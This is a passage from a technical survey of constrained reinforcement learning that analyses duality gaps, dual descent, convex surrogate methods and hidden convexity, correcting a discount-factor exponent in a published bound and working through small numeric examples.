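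The upper bound on D_θ⋆ is immediate, since removing policies can only lower D(λ). The lower bound comes from replacing the policy that maximises the Lagrangian over all policies with its approximation in the class. The change in occupancy measure bounds the resulting loss in the Lagrangian. Part of this loss is proportional to λ and has the same effect as a tighter limit, so the multiplier of the tighter problem appears in the bound. If no policy can meet the tighter limit, λ_ε is infinite and the theorem gives no finite lower bound.

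The power of 1/(1−γ) in this bound is too low. The lemma behind it bounds the total change in the normalised occupancy measure, whose entries sum to one, by ε/(1−γ). To get from this measure to a discounted value, we have to divide by 1−γ once more. Paternain and colleagues include that division in their proof of the zero gap but leave it out when they bound the change in the Lagrangian. With it, the result is

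V_r⋆ ≥ D_θ⋆ ≥ V_r⋆ − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1−γ)²,

and the tighter limit is b − B_c·ε/(1−γ)².

The printed version can fail, as a small example shows. An agent earns 1 at every step it begins in a good state. It can leave for a bad state, where it earns nothing and from which it cannot return. All costs are zero and b = 1, so the constraint has no effect and λ_ε = 0. At γ = 0.99, staying in the good state for ever is worth 100. Suppose the class contains only policies that leave the good state with probability at least 0.0001 per step. It is then ε-universal with ε = 0.0002, and its best policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or about 99.02. This value is below the printed lower bound of 99.98 but above the corrected one of 98.

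Later work repeats the lower power of 1/(1−γ). *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* has the same factor ε/(1−γ) in its theorem and the same omission in its proof. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) carries the factor over to problems with risk measures. The factor would be correct if values were multiplied by 1−γ to give per-step averages, but these papers define values as discounted sums. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the error goes to zero in proportion to ε, but the corrected bound is looser, increasingly so as the horizon grows.

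For γ = 0.99, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a Slater margin of 10 and ε = 0.0001, the theorem as printed tightens the limit by 0.01. The margin becomes 9.99, so the multiplier is at most 100/9.99, or about 10, and the loss of value is at most about (1 + 10) × 0.01 = 0.11. With the correct power, the limit tightens by 1, the multiplier is at most 100/9 ≈ 11.1, and the loss is at most about 12.1. Values in this problem cannot exceed 100, so the bound on the loss rises from about 0.1 per cent of that range to about 12 per cent. At ε = 0.001, the corrected tightening equals the whole margin, and the bound may give no guarantee.

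The theorem compares D_θ⋆ with the optimum over all policies, whereas the duality gap compares it with the best feasible policy in the class. The same tools also bound this gap. An optimal policy for the tighter limit can be approximated within the class by a policy that satisfies the cost limit b and whose reward is at most (B_r + λ_ε B_c)·ε/(1−γ)² below V_r⋆. The best feasible reward in the class and D_θ⋆ therefore both lie between this lower bound and V_r⋆, so the duality gap is at most (B_r + λ_ε B_c)·ε/(1−γ)².

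### Dual descent with a maximisation oracle

A small gap is useful only if an algorithm can solve the dual problem. Paternain and colleagues analyse dual descent, which repeats two steps. Training first finds a policy θ_{k+1} that nearly maximises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier λ_k. The multiplier then moves in proportion to the violation:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (V_c(θ_{k+1}) − b)),

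where η is the step size. This is a descent step on D, because b − V_c(θ) is the slope of the line that touches D at λ_k when θ is an exact maximiser.

The difficult part is the maximisation, since the Lagrangian is nonconvex in θ. Paternain and colleagues assume that the training algorithm always gets within δ of the maximum:

max_θ L(θ, λ) ≤ L(θ_found(λ), λ) + δ for every λ ≥ 0.

Such an assumed solver is called an oracle. They justify the assumption by arguing that standard reinforcement learning algorithms perform well in practice. Ding and colleagues object that it is unclear how to solve this nonconvex problem, so the analysis does not establish global convergence. The assumption is also stricter than it looks, because a single δ for all multipliers requires costs to become more accurate as λ grows. If the trained policy's cost is 0.1 higher than necessary, this error alone adds 0.1·λ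 to the shortfall, which is 1 at λ = 10 and 100 at λ = 1,000. However, the proof uses the assumption only at the multipliers that the algorithm visits.

Given the oracle, the convergence proof is short. Let G be the largest possible value of |V_c(θ) − b|, and let λ_θ⋆ minimise the dual function of the restricted class. One update changes the squared distance to λ_θ⋆ by at most

−2η (D(λ_k) − D_θ⋆ − δ) + η²G².

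As long as D(λ_k) exceeds D_θ⋆ by more than δ + ηG²/2 + α, for a chosen tolerance α, the squared distance falls by at least 2ηα. It cannot fall below zero, so after at most

K ≤ (λ_0 − λ_θ⋆)² / (2ηα)

updates the algorithm reaches a multiplier with D(λ_K) ≤ V_r⋆ + δ + ηG²/2 + α. The lower bound on D_θ⋆ for ε-universal classes also applies to D(λ_K), so the dual value is close to V_r⋆ from both sides.

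K counts multiplier updates, each of which requires a complete training run. Suppose γ = 0.99, costs lie between 0 and 1, and b = 25, so that G is at most 75. Setting ηG²/2 to 1 then gives a step size of about 0.00036. If the multiplier starts at 0 and its best value is 10, the bound for α = 1 is about 140,000 training runs. This is a worst case, but it explains why most implementations take a single gradient step on θ between multiplier updates. Paternain and colleagues note that earlier proofs for such methods rely on the policy changing much faster than the multiplier, so that λ is almost constant while the policy adapts. Natural-gradient methods can replace the oracle with explicit updates.

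Paternain and colleagues tested their theory in a gridworld where an agent had to cross from left to right by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each other step. When Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm was used to maximise the Lagrangian exactly for a fixed multiplier, the measured duality gap practically vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly. Both versions learned to take the safe bridge.

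The experimenters also made the policy coarser by merging neighbouring squares into blocks, which forced the agent to use the same action probabilities throughout each block. This is the same kind of restriction as p1 = p2. The gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results support the direction of the theorem, but we can infer little about the size of δ or ε for a deep network from a small gridworld with an exact solver.

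### From an optimal multiplier to a policy

The convergence theorem bounds D(λ_K). It does not bound the reward or the cost of the policy that training found for λ_K, and the two-state process shows how different these can be. With tied probabilities, the optimal multiplier is λ = 1, where the Lagrangian is p² − p + 0.5:

| Tied policy | Reward | Cost (limit 0.5) | Lagrangian at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
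| p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A perfect oracle returns p = 0, which is safe but earns nothing, or p = 1, which has twice the permitted cost. It never returns the solution, p = 0.5, because that is the worst policy at this multiplier. Changing the multiplier doesn't help, since the Lagrangian is convex in p for every multiplier. An agent that tossed a fair coin before each episode to choose between p = 0 and p = 1 would have an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5, which is the dual value.

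Removing the restriction closes the gap but does not fully solve this problem. With free probabilities and λ = 1, every policy with p2 = 1 attains the maximum of 0.5, whatever its p1. An oracle could therefore return either the solution, p1 = 0.5, or a policy such as p1 = 1, which violates the limit by 0.5.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove for problems with long-run average rewards that when the duality gap is zero, every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆, but a maximiser need not be optimal or even feasible. They also explain why maximisers that don't solve the constrained problem are common. An unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the Lagrangian at λ⋆ has a deterministic maximiser. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, that maximiser cannot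 be a solution.

In one example, an agent patrols a central region and two outer regions. From the centre it moves to either outer region, and from an outer region it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 solves the task. But if both multipliers are below 1, maximising the Lagrangian keeps the agent in the centre half of the time, and if one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that outer region for ever. When both multipliers equal 1, their optimal value, every policy maximises the Lagrangian, so the multipliers give no information about which policy to use.

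Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by making the multipliers an input to the policy and continuing to update them after training. In the patrol task, the agent then switches between policies that each break a requirement, but its long-run averages satisfy them all. They prove that the time averages satisfy the constraints with probability one and that the average reward is within a term proportional to η of the optimum, provided the policy maximises the Lagrangian for each multiplier it receives. The guarantee applies to the whole trajectory, so it is lost if the updates stop and the current policy is kept. Ordinary primal-dual training can also oscillate between such policies.

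### Lagrangian optimisers in rich classes

Stronger results exist for supervised learning, where a network minimises one expected loss subject to limits on others. This problem is a restricted version of one over a convex set of functions, much as a CMDP with a network policy is a restricted version of one over all policies. Because this is a minimisation problem, the dual value lies below the optimum rather than above it.

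*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the network class can approximate every function in its closed convex hull to within an average error of ν. If the losses change by at most M times the change in the network's output, the duality gap is at most (1 + λ̃)·Mν, where λ̃ is the sum of the multipliers of a slightly perturbed problem. The losses may be nonconvex if the data distribution and the function class meet certain conditions.

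The feasibility result is only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier satisfies the constraints. With a single constraint, this holds because if every minimiser violated the limit, a larger multiplier would improve the dual value, so the multiplier would not be optimal. In the tied two-state process, the feasible optimiser is p = 0, but training may return p = 1.

Chamon and colleagues' guarantee for the last iterate of dual training has the same limitation. It ensures that the Lagrangian's value is close to the optimum, but they state explicitly that the final network need not be near-optimal or approximately feasible. To bound both loss and constraint violation, they draw a network at random from all those produced during training.

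*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) bounds the constraint violation of every minimiser. The bound additionally requires the losses to be convex in the network's output and the main loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ_0. The Lagrangian over all functions then has a single minimiser φ(λ). Some network lies within ν of φ(λ), so the best network's Lagrangian is at most Mν(1+λ) above the minimum. By strong convexity, the best network is then at most √(2Mν(1+λ)/μ_0) from φ(λ), so its constraint values differ from those of φ(λ) by at most M times that distance.

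A further term accounts for the difference between the optimal multipliers of the restricted and unrestricted problems. The complete bound on the violation is

M · [1 + κ_1 κ_0 (1 + Δ)] · √( 2m · (Mν/μ_0) · (1 + λ_p) ).

Here m is the number of constraints, λ_p is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the network problem, and Δ is the larger of λ_p and its unrestricted counterpart. κ_0 = β/μ_0 is the ratio of the greatest curvature of the losses, β, to the least curvature of the main loss, μ_0. σ measures how far the constraint gradients are from being linearly dependent at the optimum, so κ_1 = M/σ is large when they are nearly dependent. The proof also requires a stronger form of Slater's condition. Because ν appears under a square root, a class that approximates functions 100 times better reduces the last factor only tenfold.

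Elenter and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with constraints that limited how much predictions changed with gender or race. After accuracy had settled, the network still violated at least one constraint in 85 per cent of training iterations. However, the final network and a random choice among past networks had similar accuracy and violations. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

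This theorem does not carry over directly to CMDPs. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem over all policies has no strong convexity and the Lagrangian may have many maximisers. The free two-state process is a counterexample to any direct analogue. Its policy class contains every policy, so the approximation error is zero, but the maximiser p1 = p2 = 1 violates the limit by 0.5. Adding a term to the objective can provide the missing curvature, and Lu and colleagues use a Lagrangian with an entropy term in their last-iterate analysis.

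### Are policy networks universal?

Both the small duality gap and the dual descent theorem depend on ε-universality, and Paternain and colleagues concede that common policy networks generally lack it. A network for continuous actions usually outputs just the mean of a distribution over actions, though some also output the variance. Such a network may approximate every function from states to means, but ε-universality requires it to approximate every distribution over actions.

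The shortfall can be large. When the target policy has two equally likely peaks, as in the obstacle example, and the peaks are narrow and far apart, its total difference from the best single Gaussian is about 1, out of a maximum of 2. With ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the corrected bound allows a loss of at least 10,000, although no policy's return can exceed 100.

Networks with a softmax over finitely many actions can represent several peaks, but the definition is still hard to satisfy when states are continuous, because it requires a good approximation in every state. For example, a policy might always go left on one side of a line and always go right on the other. A network whose output varies continuously with the state gives nearly the same probabilities just to either side of the line, so its error must be close to 1 or larger on at least one side.

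This obstacle comes partly from the definition. The proof of the occupancy lemma only requires the approximation error to be small on average over the states that the target policy visits, and a network can make the transition so sharp that the agent rarely encounters it. A bound based on this average would cover many more softmax networks, but it would not cover a Gaussian policy that needs two peaks in states the agent visits often.

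## Convex surrogate problems and convergence to stationary points

Dual descent relies on an oracle that nearly maximises a nonconvex Lagrangian. Yu and colleagues avoid this by solving a convex constrained problem in θ at every iteration. They prove that the resulting policies approach a stationary point of the original problem. This guarantee is weaker than global optimality, but it doesn't require a small duality gap or an expressive policy class.

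The method is a form of successive convex approximation, which replaces a difficult problem with a sequence of convex ones. Most earlier methods for nonconvex stochastic problems assumed a fixed convex feasible set. *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Liu, Lau and Kananian, 2018) allowed the constraints to be nonconvex and random too, and Yu and colleagues adapted its algorithm to CMDPs. Trust-region methods for CMDPs also solve convex approximations, but according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they lack an analysis of how far the approximation departs from the original problem.

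### One iteration of the algorithm

At iteration k, the agent runs the current policy θ_k and records a sampled reward value R_k, a sampled cost value C_k, and estimates g_r and g_c of the two policy gradients. From these it builds a quadratic surrogate for each value function:

Ṽ_r(θ) = R_k + g_r · (θ − θ_k) − τ ‖θ − θ_k‖²,

Ṽ_c(θ) = C_k + g_c · (θ − θ_k) + τ ‖θ − θ_k‖².

The first two terms are a linear approximation around θ_k. The squared term, with a fixed τ > 0, makes the reward surrogate concave and the cost surrogate convex.

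One trajectory gives only a noisy surrogate, so the algorithm keeps running averages:

V̄_r,k(θ) = (1 − ρ_k) V̄_r,k−1(θ) + ρ_k Ṽ_r(θ),

and likewise for the cost. An average of such quadratics is again a quadratic, so the algorithm has to store only its coefficients. It then solves the convex subproblem

maximise V̄_r,k(θ) subject to V̄_c,k(θ) ≤ b.

With one constraint, the subproblem's feasible set is a ball, and the solution is the point in the ball nearest to the maximiser of the reward surrogate.

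The ball can be empty even if the original problem is feasible. In that case the algorithm solves a relaxed feasibility problem, which minimises α subject to V̄_c,k(θ) ≤ b + α. This problem omits the reward, and its solution is the minimiser of the cost surrogate. Without averaging, the minimiser is θ_k − g_c/(2τ), an ordinary gradient step that reduces cost.

Let θ̄_k be the solution of whichever problem the algorithm solved. The policy moves only part of the way towards it:

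θ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k) θ_k + η_k θ̄_k.

A one-dimensional example without averaging shows the three possible cases. Let θ_k = 0, b = 1, g_r = 2, g_c = 1 and τ = 1. The reward surrogate peaks at θ = 1, but the constraint keeps the solution well below that:

| Sampled cost | Permitted θ | Solution θ̄_k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.09 to 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | −0.72 to −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1.5 | None | −0.5, from the relaxed problem |

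In general, the unaveraged subproblem has a solution as long as the sampled violation is at most ‖g_c‖²/(4τ), which is 0.25 here.

Yu and colleagues make an error when they sample values over an infinite horizon. Like Ding and colleagues, they end each trajectory at random and add up the undiscounted values, but they then multiply the sum by 1−γ. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper rightly doubted this scaling, because the plain sum is already unbiased. At γ = 0.99, the extra factor makes a discounted cost of 50 appear as 0.5 on average, which meets a limit of 1 although the true cost is 50 times that limit. Dropping the factor, or multiplying the limit by 1−γ as well, corrects the error.

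### Why the policy must move more slowly than the averages

The running averages have to describe the current policy, but they contain data from older policies. Averaging over more iterations reduces noise but makes the data more out of date.

Suppose the true cost rises by 0.01 per iteration and each sample has a standard deviation of 1. With a constant weight ρ = 0.1, the running average of the samples settles at a standard deviation of about 0.23 and lags 0.09 behind the true cost. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 but the lag grows to 0.99. The lag is roughly the change per iteration divided by ρ.

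The change per iteration is proportional to η_k, so the lag is of order η_k/ρ_k. ρ_k must go to zero to remove the noise, and η_k must go to zero faster to remove the lag, so that η_k/ρ_k → 0. Otherwise the surrogates could keep reflecting earlier policies, and the subproblem's solution might satisfy the constraint only for outdated costs.

The theorem also requires the sums of η_k and of ρ_k to be infinite, so that the updates can move the policy any distance, and the sums of their squares to be finite, which limits the accumulated noise. Yu and colleagues suggest η_k = k^(−c1) and ρ_k = k^(−c2) with 0.5 < c2 < c1 < 1. With these choices, η_k/ρ_k can approach zero very slowly. Their experiment used exponents of 3/4 and 2/3, so the ratio was k^(−1/12). It is still 0.56 after 1,000 iterations and reaches 0.1 only after 10^12.

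### The convergence theorem

Yu and colleagues assume the following:

- The parameters lie in a compact set Θ, and rewards and costs are bounded.
- The sampled values and their gradients are Lipschitz continuous in θ, with one constant for all samples.
- The step sizes satisfy the conditions above, and the initial step size is small enough.
- The first policy is feasible, or else every stationary point of the cost is feasible (their Assumption 3).
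- The cost surrogate has a limit V̂_c that lies strictly below b for some θ.

Under these assumptions, if a subsequence of the policies converges to some θ̃, then θ̃ is a stationary point with probability one over the random samples. Because Θ is compact, at least one subsequence converges. The whole sequence may still fail to converge, since different subsequences may converge to different stationary points.

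The proof first shows that averaging removes the noise, so the surrogates converge along the subsequence to smooth functions that match V_r and V_c in value and gradient at θ̃. It then uses the analysis of the 2018 algorithm to show that the violation vanishes in the limit and that θ̃ solves the limiting convex problem. The KKT conditions of that problem involve only values and gradients at θ̃, so they are also the KKT conditions of the original problem.

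Yu and colleagues call the last assumption Slater's condition, but it concerns the limiting surrogate and not the CMDP. It holds automatically if V_c(θ̃) < b. If V_c(θ̃) = b and θ̃ lies in the interior of Θ, the surrogate falls below b at some point exactly when ∇V_c(θ̃) ≠ 0. This gradient condition is the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification at θ̃, and nobody can check it before knowing θ̃.

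The theorem is asymptotic and gives no convergence rate, but related methods have known rates. *Constrained Stochastic Recursive Momentum Successive Convex Approximation* (Idrees, Arora and Rajawat, 2024) combines convex surrogates with a recursive momentum estimate of the objective's gradient. With non-adaptive step sizes, the method needs as many gradient samples, up to constants, as the best methods for unconstrained problems. The paper's example is planning a trajectory around obstacles. Momentum estimates of this type usually compare gradients at two parameter vectors on the same random sample. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which samples occur, so applying the method to CMDPs would need an additional correction.

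A stationary point also need not be a good policy. In the tied two-state process with reward p², cost p and limit 0.5, the policy p = 0 satisfies the KKT conditions with λ = 0 because the reward gradient 2p is zero there, yet it has the lowest reward of any policy. If the algorithm starts at p = 0 with exact gradients, it stays there.

As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem guarantees feasibility only in the limit, so it does not cover safety during training. If the gradient of V_c has Lipschitz constant β, choosing τ ≥ β/2 makes the exact cost surrogate an upper bound on V_c, so any θ that satisfies the surrogate constraint is feasible. But the theorem permits any positive τ, and the agent has only noisy estimates, so intermediate policies can violate the constraint.

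### Infeasible stationary points

When training starts outside the feasible set, it can get stuck there. Suppose a robot's route depends on one parameter θ and its expected cost is

V_c(θ) = 3θ⁴ − 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32, with limit b = 10.

The derivative is 12θ(θ+1)(θ−2), so the cost has a local minimum of 27 at θ = −1, a local maximum of 32 at θ = 0 and a global minimum of 0 at θ = 2. We could think of θ = −1 as squeezing between two obstacles and θ = 2 as going around both. Only values of θ from about 1.36 to 2.47 are feasible.

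At θ = −1 the exact cost surrogate is 27 + τ(θ+1)², which never falls to the limit of 10. The subproblem therefore has no solution, and the relaxed problem returns θ = −1 again. This is an infeasible stationary point, because the policy violates the limit by 17 but no small step reduces the violation.

A Lagrangian method may escape this trap if the reward increases in the right direction. For V_r(θ) = θ and a constant λ below about 0.13, the Lagrangian increases all the way from θ = −1 to θ = 2, so gradient ascent crosses the hump. For larger λ, the Lagrangian has a local maximum to the left of the hump, which approaches θ = −1 as λ grows. The reward does not help the surrogate method with τ = 1 and exact values to escape, because its subproblem has no solution anywhere between −1 and 0 and the relaxed problem does not include the reward.

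Assumption 3 excludes these traps by requiring every stationary point of the relaxed problem, minimise α subject to V_c(θ) ≤ b + α, to be feasible for the original problem. In the interior of Θ, this means that V_c(θ) ≤ b wherever ∇V_c(θ) = 0. The assumption helps a method reach the feasible set but not find a good policy within it, so a reviewer who called it too strong went too far in saying that it would make the problem solvable by any method. It is still hard to verify for a neural network. Yu and colleagues point out that the assumption becomes unnecessary once any iterate is feasible, because that iterate can serve as a new starting point, and they suggest trying several initial policies.

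Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, similarly assume that every local minimum of V_c is feasible. Their Lagrangian method is a primal-dual algorithm that changes λ more slowly than θ. They prove that it converges almost surely to a fixed point under standard stability and noise conditions, and use the assumption to show that this point is feasible. Intuitively, λ keeps growing while the policy violates the limit, until the cost term dominates and θ approaches a local minimum of the cost.

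Tessler and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Assumption 3, which also excludes infeasible maxima and saddle points. In the earlier example, a Gaussian policy must steer past an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean that can vary between −2 and 2. If the permitted crash probability is 5 per cent, Assumption 3 fails because a mean of 0 is an infeasible stationary point, where the crash probability reaches its maximum of 99 per cent. The assumption of Tessler and colleagues holds, because the crash probability has local minima only at −2 and 2, where crashes almost never happen. Sampling noise would normally push a policy away from a maximum, so Assumption 3 rules out some harmless problems. But Yu and colleagues can drop Assumption 3 when the first policy is feasible, whereas the proof of Tessler and colleagues uses their assumption for every starting point.

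Tessler and colleagues extend their result to a critic that learns a discounted penalty while the constraint applies to another quantity, such as average torque. The extension requires every local minimum of the discounted penalty to satisfy the actual constraint. They argue that this condition can hold for a robot if gradient descent leads from any θ to a policy with zero torque, which minimises both quantities. In their tests on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25 per cent, the final averages ranged from 15.2 to 26.7 per cent, with three above the limit.

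### Constraint qualifications and Fritz John points

The general theory of nonconvex constrained optimisation gives similar guarantees. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* that methods in this area converge to approximate KKT points under strong constraint qualifications. The only exception they found is a method by Jia and Grimmer, which needs no such qualification but guarantees only approximate Fritz John points.

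A feasible θ is a Fritz John point if there are numbers μ_0, μ_1 ≥ 0, not both zero, with

μ_0 ∇V_r(θ) = μ_1 ∇V_c(θ) and μ_1 (V_c(θ) − b) = 0.

If μ_0 is positive, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions with λ = μ_1/μ_0. If μ_0 is zero, the conditions no longer involve the reward and require only V_c(θ) = b and ∇V_c(θ) = 0.

The case μ_0 = 0 can occur at an optimum. Let V_r(θ) = θ and V_c(θ) = b + θ³. The feasible policies are those with θ ≤ 0, and every θ < 0 satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition holds. The optimum is θ = 0, but the cost gradient is zero there, so no λ satisfies 1 = λ · 0. The problem therefore has no exact KKT point for a method to find, even though its solution is obvious. If the limit is tightened slightly so that the optimum moves to θ = −0.1, the multiplier is about 33. At θ = −0.01 it is about 3,300.

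Fritz John points can also be poor solutions. With the same cost and V_r(θ) = −θ, the point θ = 0 is still a Fritz John point, even though moving left increases the reward and reduces the cost. Yu and colleagues' theorem excludes θ = 0 in both examples because the limiting surrogate b + τθ² never falls below b. Fatkhullin and colleagues reach global optima without constraint qualifications, but only for problems that an invertible change of variables makes convex.

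### The linear-quadratic experiment

Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a constrained linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control. The state x had 15 dimensions and the control u had 8. The objective and the constraint were both sums over time of quadratic functions of x and u. The controller was linear, u = −Fx, where the matrix F has 120 adjustable entries. Both sums are nonconvex in F, but the policy was not a neural network. The experiment searched only for the best linear controller, and they note that the best controller for the constrained problem may not be linear.

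They drew the system matrices at random and sampled each initial state uniformly from a cube. They set F to zero at the start and chose the constraint so that both this initial controller and the unconstrained optimum violated it. In the run they plotted, the controller became feasible after about 100 iterations.

The comparison method applied gradient descent to F and gradient ascent to λ. The results below are means and standard deviations over 50 replicates, and a lower objective is better:

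| | Surrogate method | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest objective | 30.689 ± 0.114 | 30.693 ± 0.113 |
| Iterations to reach it | 2,001 ± 1,172 | 7,492 ± 1,780 |
| Iterations to come within 0.02% | 604 ± 722 | 5,464 ± 2,116 |

The two methods found equally good controllers, but the surrogate method needed about a quarter as many updates to reach its best value and a ninth as many to come close. These counts do not measure computing time, because each surrogate update also requires solving a subproblem. Every replicate reached a feasible point, so Assumption 3 was not needed.

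The experiment was much easier than typical deep reinforcement learning. The algorithm used the known system matrices to compute values and gradients, and the only randomness came from the initial state. Without the constraint, policy gradients provably reach the global optimum of this problem. The results show that the method works on a smooth nonconvex problem with mild noise, but they don't show how it would perform with a deep policy and long random trajectories.

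### Deep actor-critic versions

Yu and colleagues also describe a version with a critic, but their theorem covers only the version that samples whole trajectories. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) extended the theory to deep critics. Its policy is Gaussian, with neural networks for the mean and spread, and its objective and constraints are long-run averages per step instead of discounted sums.

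Earlier analyses often assumed that the critic becomes accurate before each policy update, which requires many interactions with the environment. The single-loop method updates the critic only once or a few times per policy update. It uses two sets of critic networks. The first set learns from each new observation, and the second keeps a slow-moving average of the first set's weights and is used to compute the policy gradients. The method also reuses recent observations from older policies, which biases the gradient, but the bias vanishes if the policy changes slowly enough.

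Wang and colleagues update the policy almost as Yu and colleagues do, with the same relaxed problem and damped step. One difference is that Wang and colleagues average the estimated values and gradients and then build a new surrogate around the current θ, whereas Yu and colleagues average the surrogates themselves. The step sizes must now satisfy β_t/α_t → 0, where β_t is the step size for the policy and α_t weights the averages. In one example that Wang and colleagues give for their theory, this ratio is t^(−0.06), which takes about 100,000 updates to fall to one half.

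They prove that, from a feasible start, every limit point that satisfies Slater's condition is almost surely a KKT point up to an error of order m^(−1/6)·√(log m), where m is the width of the critic networks. The error also applies to the constraint, so the limiting policy may slightly violate it. The proof treats a wide critic as nearly linear in its weights and assumes that this linear version can represent the true value functions. The error shrinks slowly with width. Ignoring constants, the expression is 0.98 for the width of 128 used in the experiments and 0.37 for a width of one million.

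If the algorithm starts from an infeasible point, it either reaches an approximate KKT point or ends in what Wang and colleagues call the undesired set. This set consists of infeasible stationary points of the largest constraint violation, such as θ = −1 in the example above. They too recommend trying several random starting points.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on wireless power control, a simulated car and a linear-quadratic regulator, with ten random seeds each. The car had to push a box to a goal while keeping its average cost per step below 0.025. The single-loop method and PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, both met this limit, but the single-loop method earned more reward. CPO failed on the task. Wang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to its convergence guarantee, but they relaxed the guarantee's conditions in the experiments, for example by keeping the critic's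 step size constant. The theorem therefore did not apply to these runs, and the results are better evidence for the algorithm's practical design than for the theory.

*Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) builds on this method to reduce inefficient and possibly unsafe exploration. At each step, the agent chooses at random between a new neural policy, policies from related tasks and hand-written rules. Training adjusts the probabilities of these choices and the parameters of the new policy. It also uses stored data from the older policies, with a weight ξ_t that goes to zero fast enough for the sum of α_t ξ_t to be finite. Without this condition, data from other policies could permanently bias the surrogates.

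The theorem again guarantees approximate KKT points from a feasible start. Giving almost all of the initial probability to a reused rule that is known to be safe could provide such a start, though the experiments began with equal probabilities. Liu and colleagues also prove finite-time rates, but only for the average error of the estimated values and gradients. These rates do not bound the policy's distance from a KKT point after a given number of updates.

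In simulations of power control for a base station with eight antennas and four users, the 2026 method reached a feasible, low-power policy sooner than its 2023 predecessor and ended with the lowest power of all the methods compared. The agent relied on the older policies mainly at the beginning and then shifted towards the new one. However, the stated step sizes were t^(−0.2) for the choice probabilities and t^(−0.6) for the averages. The ratio of the first to the second therefore grows during training, although the theorem requires it to go to zero.

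## Hidden convexity and global solutions

A KKT point of a nonconvex problem can be far from optimal, but if the problem has hidden convexity, every KKT point is a global optimum. A change of variables makes such a problem convex, and an algorithm can benefit from this without knowing the change of variables.

### One change of variables for reward and cost

Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, define the property for problems without a cost limit, and Fatkhullin and colleagues extend it to constrained ones. Let h be an invertible map from a convex parameter set Θ to a bounded convex set U. The constrained problem is hidden convex if

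V_r(θ) = R(h(θ)) and V_c(θ) = C(h(θ))

for a concave function R and a convex function C on U, and if some ω > 0 satisfies

‖h(θ) − h(θ')‖ ≥ ω ‖θ − θ'‖ for all θ and θ' in Θ.

The modulus ω limits how much h can shrink distances, so a small move in U never requires a large change in the parameters.

A one-dimensional example shows why ω must be positive. Suppose we maximise θ² over δ ≤ θ ≤ 1. The change of variables u = θ² makes the objective linear and has modulus ω = 2δ. If δ = 0, the map is still invertible, but ω = 0 and gradient ascent started at θ = 0 stays there, even though θ = 0 minimises the objective.

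If the modulus is positive and h is differentiable, every KKT point is a global optimum. By the chain rule, ∇V_r(θ) − λ∇V_c(θ) equals the transposed Jacobian of h times ∇R(u) − λ∇C(u). The modulus condition makes the Jacobian invertible, so the gradient expression in θ is zero only if the one in u is zero. A KKT point in θ therefore corresponds to a KKT point of the convex problem in u, which is a global optimum.

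Some simple problems are not hidden convex. Hidden convexity and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap, because the dual function is the same in θ as in u. The tied two-state process with reward p² and cost p has a duality gap of 0.25, so no change of variables makes it convex.

The same map h must also work for both reward and cost. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if reward and cost need different maps. They encode an integer programme using the constraint z = cos(2πy) and a penalty for z ≠ 1, which together push y towards whole numbers. The printed proof gives the penalty a weight of one, which still allows y to differ slightly from an integer, but a large enough weight repairs the argument.

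### Occupancy measures as the change of variables

In a CMDP, the occupancy measure serves as u for both reward and cost. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, used this structure for objectives that are concave functions of the occupancy measure. Examples are its entropy, which is high when an agent explores many states and actions evenly, and its closeness to an expert's behaviour. Such objectives are not sums of rewards, so the usual value functions do not apply. Zhang and colleagues still proved convergence to the global optimum for tabular policies and exact gradients, with an error of order 1/t after t updates. A convex CMDP also allows the constraint to be a convex function of the occupancy measure.

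For tabular policies, h maps action probabilities to frequencies, and its inverse is the formula that recovers a policy from a solution of the linear programme. The modulus ω depends on how often the agent visits each state. In the two-state process, h(p1, p2) = (p1, p1·p2). If p1 = 0, the agent never reaches B, so every p2 gives the same frequencies and h has no inverse. Requiring p1 ≥ 0.01 restores the inverse, but ω is then at most 0.01. A starting distribution that gives every state positive probability keeps every state's frequency above zero, though some may still be tiny in a large state space.

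### The curved path between two policies

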